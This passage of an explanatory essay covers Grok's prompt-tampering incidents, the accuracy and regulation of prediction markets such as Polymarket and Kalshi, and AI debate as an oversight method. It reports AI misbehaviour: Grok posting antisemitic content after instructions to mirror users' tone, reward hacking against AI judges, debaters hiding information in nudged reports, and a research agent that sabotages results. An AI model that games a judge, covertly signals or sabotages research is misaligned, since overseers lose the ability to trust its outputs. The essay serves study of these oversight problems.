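After the first failure, xAI said it hoped publishing the prompts would strengthen users' trust in Grok "as a truth-seeking AI". After the second, it apologised for what it called horrific behaviour. Both times, the company gave a cause within days and changed something, which is more than many operators do.

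When xAI called the change to Grok's prompt an "unauthorized modification", it also admitted that whoever made it had got around its review process. One person could therefore alter the answers Grok gave to everyone on X. The phrase suggests that a person broke the rules and Grok was otherwise sound, but the weakness is in the mechanism, and punishing that person would not fix it. Because every reply depends on the same prompt, this weakness produces the most extreme form of correlated error.

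A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. Two people had bypassed the same safeguard within three months, and a weak safeguard explains that better than either person's character. The repairs xAI announced in May concerned review and monitoring, which suggests that the company understood this even though its explanation emphasised the breach.

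Grok would have given the same wrong answers if xAI's managers had approved the "unauthorized" instruction. Whether a mechanism tracks the truth depends on how its verdicts vary with the facts, not on whether a manager approved its instructions. Stricter review therefore protects users from employees who act without permission, but not from a company that wants a particular answer. Angie Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that she was worried about Grok giving "pre-authorized answers" on sensitive subjects, according to The Sun Malaysia.

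The July failure shows the limits of review. xAI did not blame a rogue employee for it, but identified instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was replying to and not to worry about offending people. A reviewer could have approved each of these as a way to make the bot more engaging. The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's account, saying that in one widely shared example, nobody in the conversation had posted anything bigoted before Grok did.

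Because xAI had published Grok's prompts, outsiders could see that the company had recently told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, and that it deleted the line once the antisemitic posts began. Without the public record, they would have had to rely on the company's account of what had changed. But the published files did not include the code that xAI later blamed, and they do not show how the company trained the model or which documents Grok retrieves. Users also cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

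Grok can't help find the cause. When the AI expert David Caswell asked it who had changed its prompt in May, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, AFP reported. A chatbot that can't see its operator's records can only guess, even if its answer sounds confident.

It is hard to say how much the truth-seeking label influenced xAI's response. The company appealed to the label when it published the prompts, and a company that had promised only entertainment might have felt less need to publish them. But the posts made news around the world, and the July failure came just before the launch of a new model, Grok 4, so almost any company would have wanted to explain itself.

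Grok's ordinary errors are a better test of the promise, because no scandal forces xAI to respond to them. xAI did not give an error rate for fact-checks in either of its statements, or offer to notify people who had received a wrong answer. Corrections would be hard to deliver anyway. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of the users in its sample had called on Grok only once, so xAI would have to directly contact most of the people Grok misinformed.

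## Prediction markets and pooled forecasts

xAI gives no error rate for Grok's fact-checks, but the prediction market Polymarket devotes a whole web page to its accuracy. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. News outlets often report the price as the event's probability, so a contract trading at 70 cents becomes "a 70% chance". Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, calls the company a "global truth machine". Many American states call the same kind of product gambling.

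### How bets become a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a council approves a housing scheme. A trader who thinks approval is 80% likely should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for a "yes", and one who thinks it is 40% likely should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a "no". If one trader offers 70 cents for "yes" and another offers 30 cents for "no", the exchange matches them, holds the dollar and gives it to whoever turns out to be right.

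The price depends on both what traders believe and how much they bet. If nine traders with $100 each think approval is 40% likely, and one with $2,100 thinks it is 80% likely, their average belief is 44%. But if they all spend everything, the price settles at 70 cents, because $2,100 buys 3,000 "yes" contracts at 70 cents and $900 buys 3,000 "no" contracts at 30 cents.

If the rich trader has read the council's minutes and the others haven't, 70% could be a better forecast than 44%. Traders who are often wrong also lose money, which reduces their influence, and anyone who spots a bad price can profit by trading against it. So a market can be accurate even when most of its traders are badly informed, but only if the well-informed ones have enough money and a reason to bet it.

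### What makes a forecast good

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a hit rate of 70%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, the seven events that happened contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and the other three contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. A forecaster who said 99% for all ten events would have the same 70% hit rate but a score of 0.29, because confident forecasts add the most to the score when they are wrong.

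A calibrated forecaster will be "wrong" on three in ten events forecast at 70%, so those three misses are not a fault in the forecasts. A single miss is therefore very weak evidence that a forecaster is bad. Suppose a worse forecaster's 70% events happen only 60% of the time. A miss is only a third more likely from that forecaster (40% against 30%), and it would take about 170 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

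### Pooling without a market

An organiser can also average the forecasts. The average of 90% and 99% is 94.5%. Another method converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), averages those, and converts the result back, which gives 96.8%. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasters who are nearly certain, which helps if their confidence is justified.

Neither method accounts for how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, the three pieces justify odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three people read the same article, the right answer is still 70%. Some organisers therefore push the pooled forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds, but they have to estimate how much the evidence overlaps.

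Averaging forecasts improves on the typical member of the pool only when the members disagree. For any one event, the Brier score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If three forecasters say 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their individual scores average 0.097, and the pooled forecast has a score of 0.090.

This matters for pools of AI models, which tend to make the same mistakes. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that a pool of twelve models forecast about as well as a crowd of 925 people, though the study used only 31 questions and could have missed a sizeable difference. The models also leaned towards "yes", a shared error that averaging can't remove. The same year, Danny Halawi and colleagues built an AI forecasting system with a Brier score of 0.179, worse than a human crowd's 0.149. A weighted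 mixture of the two scored 0.146, because a weaker forecaster can still help a pool if it makes different mistakes. Both studies used models that are long out of date, so they are poor evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are today.

### Polymarket's accuracy figure

Polymarket puts its accuracy at 98.6% four hours before a market resolves and 90.1% a month before. These are hit rates, which count a market as right if the outcome traders favoured happened, whether they gave it a 51% or a 99% chance.

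Four hours before the end, many questions are almost settled. A football team may be three goals up, or the votes may already be in. Questions with many candidates are easy for a different reason. An award with 20 nominees can produce 20 yes-or-no markets, 19 of which must end in "no". Someone who had never heard of the nominees could give each a 5% chance and achieve a 95% hit rate. Their Brier score would be 0.0475, better than the 0.0627 that Polymarket reports.

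About 74% of Polymarket's markets end in "no", so anyone could be right that often by always predicting "no". Giving every market the same 26% chance would score about 0.19 on the Brier measure, where lower is better, so the prices clearly contain a lot of information. But the headline figure exaggerates how much they help with a question that is still open.

A 2025 analysis by the data scientist Alex McCullough left out extreme probabilities. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reported that it found 94% accuracy four hours before the outcome and 90% one month before. The four-hour result implies a miss rate about four times as high as Polymarket's own figure does. The two calculations cover different periods, so the exclusion of extreme probabilities may not explain all of the gap.

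### The same price can mean different things

The largest of the recent independent studies is Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades on Polymarket and its main American rival, Kalshi, up to the end of 2025. Le fitted this equation to groups of trades:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is zero and b is one, the price is calibrated. When b is above one, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. When b is below one, prices are too extreme. The table converts Le's values of b for Kalshi into the real chance behind a 70-cent price, on the assumption that a is zero:

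| Subject | Last hour | One to two days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 76% |

Prices long before an outcome is known may be too close to 50 cents partly because a bet ties up money. A trader who is certain that a 95-cent contract will pay out $1 in a year earns only about 5% by buying it, which may not be worth the trouble. But prices in political markets were too close to 50 cents even in the last day or two, when tying up money costs almost nothing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

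Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, which makes the finding more convincing. Other details are less certain. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is statistical noise. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades came from only 6,609 markets, many of which depended on the same few elections, so the evidence is much weaker than one would expect from the number of trades.

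Other work also finds that accuracy varies. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an independent check that began with 7,661 markets, found that calibration was better closer to resolution. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), a single calibration curve can hide opposite errors in cheap and expensive contracts. A newspaper that prints "70%" would help readers more if it also reported how often contracts at that price, on the same subject and equally far from resolution, had paid out.

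### The truth machine

Coplan claims much more than calibration. He told *60 Minutes* that Polymarket was "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Good Judgment checked this claim in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* and found that its own professional forecasters did better than Polymarket on questions about central banks. But Good Judgment sells forecasts, and it tested only that one subject.

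When Polymarket partnered with X in June 2025, Coplan called them the "two top truth seeking apps on the internet", according to Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you*. He has also called his company "News 2.0". Dow Jones publishes Polymarket's probabilities in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*.

Kalshi has made a more modest claim for its data, which its spokesperson, Elisabeth Diana, called "a strong complement to the news" in Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem*. But Kalshi advertised itself to customers as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

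### When something goes wrong

Critics and promoters both tend to treat any failure as evidence about the forecasts, but most of the embarrassing ones had other causes:

| What went wrong | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| An unlikely outcome happened | Zohran Mamdani's win in New York's 2025 mayoral primary | Nothing, unless such upsets happen too often |
| The exchange settled a question badly | Polymarket's market on a US–Ukraine minerals deal | Clearer rules and independent judges |
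| A trader may have had secret information | Bets on the fall of Venezuela's president | Identity checks and penalties |
| The company posted something false | Polymarket's claim about New York's grocery stores | A correction |
| An AI feature invented news | Polymarket's election timelines | Checking, or switching the feature off |

Traders favoured Andrew Cuomo for most of the New York campaign, and nearly all the polls had him ahead. The traders could read those polls, so the market's error was probably not independent of the pollsters'. If Mamdani's contract had traded at 25 cents, his win would have been an upset that should happen one time in four. The exchanges paid the people who had bet on him and had no false statement to retract.

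### Who decides what happened

Before an exchange can pay anyone, somebody has to decide whether the event took place. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. The rules covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and the post questions whether missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift would count. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. At Polymarket, anyone can propose an answer with a deposit, and if others keep disputing it, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and voters may have bet on the outcome themselves.

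In March 2025, a vote of token holders resolved a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States as "yes", although the two countries had not signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but refused to refund anyone because this "wasn't a market failure". It treated the result as final because the procedure was complete. Unlike a lottery draw, which decides who wins, the vote had no effect on whether the two governments had made a deal.

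Mistakes like this can also distort accuracy figures, which normally score prices against the official result. If traders expect the vote to produce the wrong result and push the price to 95 cents, that price will count as an accurate forecast of something that never happened.

After an air strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, Kalshi settled its market on his departure at the last price before he died, because its rules ruled out a full payout on a death. Customers sued, alleging that Kalshi had not shown them the exception clearly enough. Traders who expected Khamenei to lose power were right but didn't get the dollar they thought they had been promised. Their complaint is about marketing and small print, so evidence that Kalshi's prices are well calibrated can't resolve it.

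### Insiders

In January 2026 a Polymarket account made more than $400,000 from bets placed shortly before American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The timing raised suspicions that the trader had known about the operation.

Whether insider trading seems like a failure depends largely on how the market is described. If its purpose is to find the truth, an insider is useful, because their bets move the price towards the right answer. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to develop prediction markets, has argued for this reason that they should allow insider trading. If the market is a game, the insider has cheated everyone on the other side of the bet. Ordinary traders may then leave, and without them insiders have nobody to win money from, so the price could become less informative in the long run. Insiders' bets on a military operation might also warn its target.

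Accuracy statistics can't settle this, because an insider's bets improve them. Enforcement is also difficult on Polymarket's main exchange, because people can trade under pseudonyms and there are so many markets to monitor. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 435,672 markets settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered.

### False posts and invented news

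Both companies use social media to draw attention to their markets. On 3 August 2026 Polymarket posted that Mamdani, by then mayor, would require shoppers to show ID at city-owned grocery stores. Mamdani said they would not need it. Popular Information found that the post had 19.6 million views and no correction. Polymarket also posted on the eve of a Los Angeles primary that Mayor Karen Bass had a 64% chance of re-election, without making clear that the figure was for the whole contest, which would not end until November. The price may have been reasonable, but readers could easily have applied it to the primary.

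Kalshi wrongly suggested that the United States and Denmark were in "technical talks" about buying Greenland, and deleted the post after Denmark corrected it. Diana told Axios that Kalshi "sometimes (rarely)" relies on inaccurate sources when moving fast, and contrasted getting "three posts wrong in the hundreds we put out" with making up news for engagement. This defends a false statement by citing how rare such errors are. The defence would be more persuasive if Kalshi published a count of its errors, and it doesn't help people who saw the post but never noticed the deletion. Polymarket didn't reply to Axios or to Popular Information.

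Polymarket also publishes AI-written timelines meant to explain its price movements. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), researchers at Columbia's Tow Center downloaded more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. They sent the Associated Press 353 links that supposedly led to its stories, and the agency confirmed that none was authentic. One entry contained a false report that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president. Another attributed news of a deal between the United States and Iran to the *Financial Times*, but linked to a site in a pro-Russian influence network.

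The 353 links are one kind of error involving one news agency, and the researchers found others, so we can't divide 353 by 65,000 and conclude that the timelines are 99.5% accurate. The prices may have been sound even where the explanations were nonsense. But if traders believe an invented announcement and bet on it, their bets will affect the price, at least until somebody better informed bets against them.

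A small notice calls the timelines an "experimental AI-generated summary" that plays no part in how the market resolves. Polymarket's terms go further and require users to agree that they aren't relying on any information on the site "for any purpose". This is a sharp shift from describing the site as a truth machine. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Columbia Journalism Review that such terms may make it harder for individual users to sue but don't restrict a state attorney general who alleges deception.

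### Derivatives or gambling

The main legal dispute is over who regulates these markets. Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, exclusive jurisdiction over "swaps" traded on the exchanges it oversees. Swaps include contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". If Kalshi's contracts are swaps, it can offer them nationwide under one federal regulator. If they are bets, it needs state gambling licences and must pay state gambling taxes.

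Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can enforce their gambling laws against prediction markets. The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi, holding that its sports contracts are swaps (Paul, Weiss, *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction*). In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed Nevada to enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts but sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court (*KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously for Ohio and Tennessee in September (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*).

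The Ninth Circuit judges said part of the "crucial context" was that Kalshi advertised its product as legal sports betting while telling the court it was something else. This is rare direct evidence of a court citing an operator's description of its own product as a reason to rule against it, though Kalshi had described the product as betting rather than as a way to find the truth.

Kalshi would probably have lost whatever its advertisements said. The judges pointed out that a customer can bet at a Caesars sportsbook that the Las Vegas Raiders will win by more than 7.5 points, or buy a contract on the same result from Kalshi, and that both are wagers. A lower court in Nevada had already refused to protect another exchange, Crypto.com, because it read the statute as covering whether an event takes place, not who wins it. It then applied the same reasoning to Kalshi.

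On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that allows most sports contracts but restricts those on matters such as player injuries and refereeing decisions. It takes effect 60 days after its official publication. The Ninth Circuit had relied partly on an older CFTC rule that banned contracts involving gaming, and Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, says the new rule makes that point moot (Sieroty, 2026). But the court also held that sports contracts aren't swaps, and a rule about which swaps are acceptable doesn't obviously change that holding. Kalshi plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

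European regulators have mostly agreed with the American states. Gambling authorities in France, Belgium, Romania and the Netherlands, among others, have treated Polymarket as unlicensed gambling.

### Whether prices inform the public

The industry's best argument is that its prices are useful to people who never place a bet. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, called the markets a "source of reliable information". It cited a Federal Reserve paper which found that Kalshi's prices can quickly incorporate economic news and may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. For example, a survey may report only that economists expect inflation of 3%, while a set of contracts can also show central bankers and businesses how likely traders think 4% is.

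A contract can have an informative price and still be a bet, because a bookmaker's odds contain information too. The CFTC replies that a bookmaker sets its own odds, while a market's prices come from its traders. The two do work differently, but that matters less to a customer putting $50 on the Raiders.

The CFTC's proposal is the strongest sign that a truth-finding description has influenced an official decision. It made information value one factor in judging whether a contract is in the public interest, although K&L Gates' *Rewriting the Rulebook* (2026) notes that no single factor would decide the matter. But the law governing the CFTC already lists discovering prices as a purpose of derivatives markets, so the agency could have included this factor without Coplan's slogan. Politics also explains the agency's change of policy better than the slogan does, because the markets were promoting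 their forecasts both before and after the leadership changed. In May 2024, under its previous leadership, the CFTC proposed banning contracts on elections and sports. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew that proposal in February 2026.

The claim that prediction markets find the truth probably doesn't explain most of the trading. Over 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 were on sports, and people who bet on football are unlikely to do it to inform the public. This may be changing, since sports had fallen to 58% of trading volume by November 2026. Media companies are a more plausible audience for the claim, because they have a reason to print a probability only if they think it is informative.

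Regulators are starting to address how prediction markets are promoted. On 3 December the CFTC proposed restrictions on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and displays that look like a bookmaker's odds, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The restriction on displays would change how a contract looks but not what the customer can win or lose.

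## Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the model the judge prefers. A prediction market needs a question that events will eventually answer, because it pays the traders who turn out to be right, but debate is meant for questions that people may never be able to settle independently. Debate therefore finds the truth only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

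### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. It has four steps:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
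4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both models get better at winning.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge has to assess only the last point, even though the debate has not covered other considerations, such as beaches or the weather. This is supposed to work because a skilled debater uses its best argument, so the arguments it left out would not have changed the result.

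The council's flood-checking service also uses debate, but its product is the judge's verdict. In the original design, the verdict matters mainly during training. Once the models have learned to win, developers can skip the debate and use a model's opening answer. A wrong verdict during training rewards a bad answer, which the model may learn to repeat.

### Why winning might mean being right

The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar will lose to a good opponent, and both models will end up telling the truth because nothing else wins. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and they spend several pages on how it could fail. Judges may believe whatever they want to hear, or fail to follow a long argument. Training could also cycle: both models become honest and forget how to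 expose lies, and then the first to lie again wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) develops a mathematical framework for the problem.

Debate's inventors described it as a game and hypothesized that playing it would reveal the truth. This is much more careful than Polymarket's description of itself as a "truth machine", although the researchers had less to gain from overclaiming than a company looking for customers.

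### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can shrink a hard question until a weak judge can answer it. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are really 25. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

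| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 and 11 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 and 5 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 95–97 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 95–96 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 95 is prime. The judge divides it by 5, gets 19, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice's counts for the two halves had to add up to her total at every split, so she could move the extra prime around but not remove it. If she had said 25 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. With a range of a billion numbers, they would need about 30 splits instead of seven, and the judge would still test only one number.

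The judge learns that 26 is wrong but not that 25 is right. The example also relies on Bob knowing which half contains the error and on the judge getting the last step right.

### What the proofs guarantee

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, offers one way to measure how much debate could help a judge. A judge limited to quick computations can solve only fairly easy problems alone. If one AI model offers solutions, the judge can also handle problems whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets the judge handle a class of problems called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

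The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) weakens the assumption about computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater's work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater can do exponentially more.

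The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three give its inputs and result. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

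Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and they have found it in experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

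*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob the easier job of estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a claim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to his error. If she divides the possible factors into four ranges and neither of them knows where the factor is, Bob can give each range a 75% chance of being empty. Alice will probably pick an empty range, where his estimate is 25 points too low. If she divides that range again, his error shrinks to about six points, and it keeps shrinking with further divisions, so she can no longer gain much from a flaw that she can't find either.

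The protocol guarantees that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probability of each part change the conclusion only slightly. The claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few bad studies won't overturn it. A long mathematical proof is unstable, since one false step ruins it. The protocol also guarantees that a dishonest Alice will lose on average to a Bob who does comparable work, whether or not her argument is stable. It rejects unstable arguments even when their conclusions are true, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

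These guarantees concern averages, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. They also require the questions to meet strict conditions. In the drug example, the stability measure is 4 (lower is better). For debates five levels deep at that stability, the theorem guarantees 95% correct answers only if each of its two main assumptions fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. Training might work well under looser conditions, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

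Even if an honest strategy would win, training may not find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) constructed cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones could after a fixed number of mistakes. A small error rate in the judge can also become a much larger one in the model. In the paper's worst cases, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d is the number debaters would make while learning from a perfect judge.

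### A correct verdict from selected facts

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose a debater can use either of two genuine documents to prove that the site flooded, and always chooses the one that embarrasses a particular consultant. After a hundred accurate verdicts, the council may think much worse of that consultant than the full record justifies.

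*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom mathematically in a protocol where one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation. Its opponent can successfully challenge only reports that are wrong by more than a small margin. The debater can nudge its reports within that margin to convey information about an unrelated question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Small nudges don't affect who wins. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a check for deviations that persist over several rounds, but this makes more work for the judge and limits only the strategy studied.

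An operator could therefore have excellent evidence that its debates end in true verdicts and still be wrong to tell users they can trust everything in the transcript. Measuring the verdicts' accuracy would not reveal the problem, because every verdict could be correct.

### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. The paper reports five experiments with a total of 507 non-experts, using claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. In the basic experiment, participants chose between the statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants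 to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028), which is consistent with 38 and then 53 people being right in a group of 92. The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss, and with so few people the margin of error is about ten points. A council relying on one such judge would still get roughly two verdicts in five wrong. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

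Participants who heard from a single AI adviser didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison somewhat favors debate because the researchers assigned the adviser the true statement in some runs and the false one in others. A persuasive adviser would therefore have misled about as many people as it helped. The result is a good reason to prefer a debate to one adviser of unknown honesty, but it doesn't show that debate beats an adviser that is trying to be right.

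Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the rise was not statistically significant in their own test (p = 1.0), so it could easily be chance.

Persuasion can lead people away from the truth as well as toward it. In a study of 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

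An earlier experiment tested more directly whether lying is harder. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four AI models took on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The models won more often when they argued for the side they had taken. This fits the claim that lying is harder, but the judge was another AI model and may have shared the debaters' opinions. When a different model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better. Speaking second, which is unrelated to being right, was also a significant advantage.

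### AI judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive for most training, so developers would like weaker AI models to do the judging. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges in 2026, with mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that drop (p = 0.068). They ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, so a few apparent gains and losses would be unsurprising even if debate had no effect.

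*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers could verify the solution by running the program or checking the puzzle's answer. Their scoring gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

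In three of the five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard both the proposer and the critic than when it heard only the proposer. In the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges treated the critic's objection as testimony and checked much less themselves. This pattern is plausible but needs more testing, since there were only five pairings.

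Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to these judges. Most of their benefit came from one independent criticism, not from the exchange that followed. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether rebuttals help during training, where expecting a reply might discourage bad arguments.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the first replied before the judge decided. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage, such as by fooling the judge. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces this problem compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They add that preventing models from exploiting the judge "remains an open challenge". This is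 a serious limitation because the judge will have to evaluate arguments from trained debaters.

### A safety case that lists its own failures

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would send questions to the agent in a sealed data centre, let it work for about 12 hours, take out its paper and reset everything. The main worry in the sketch is that the agent might sabotage the research by faking results.

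Buhl and colleagues mark "defeaters" on their diagram, which are conditions that would undermine the evidence for a claim. The table simplifies their four main claims and some of the ways each could fail:

| Claim | What could make it fail |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game well | The model avoids winning strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce |
| Playing the game well means giving correct answers | Neither debater can find a flaw, a word changes meaning between steps, or judges share a bias |
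| The error rate stays low during use | Retraining happens too rarely to keep up with new kinds of question |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Small errors add up to successful sabotage over many runs |

Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses all three descriptions of an oversight mechanism. It treats training as a game, allows for a limited error rate, and compares debate with a "hypothetical truth-finding process" called M, which would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each line of reasoning. M could not be run in practice, and they only hypothesise that it would give correct answers. Because they state this as a hypothesis, readers can see exactly where the argument assumes a link to the truth, which a slogan like "truth-finding" would hide.

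Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how many errors it takes to cause serious harm. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 0.5% error rate will take about five bad ones. The safety case could hold if sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but it fails if three are enough. The sketch cautiously assumes that the model will make its errors where they do the most damage.

Several debates would also have to approve each paper before anyone used it. This offers little protection against correlated error, because a paper that exploits a mistake the judge always makes would get past every debate.

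Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they leave some evidence boxes blank. An operator that adopted the sketch would find it much harder to change the description later, because it would have acknowledged the weaknesses before anything went wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system once it is ready to deploy, when they should guide how hazards are handled throughout its life. The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism because the model's training continues during use. But people who relied on an earlier false paper would not learn from the retraining that it was false.

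### What to do about a wrong verdict

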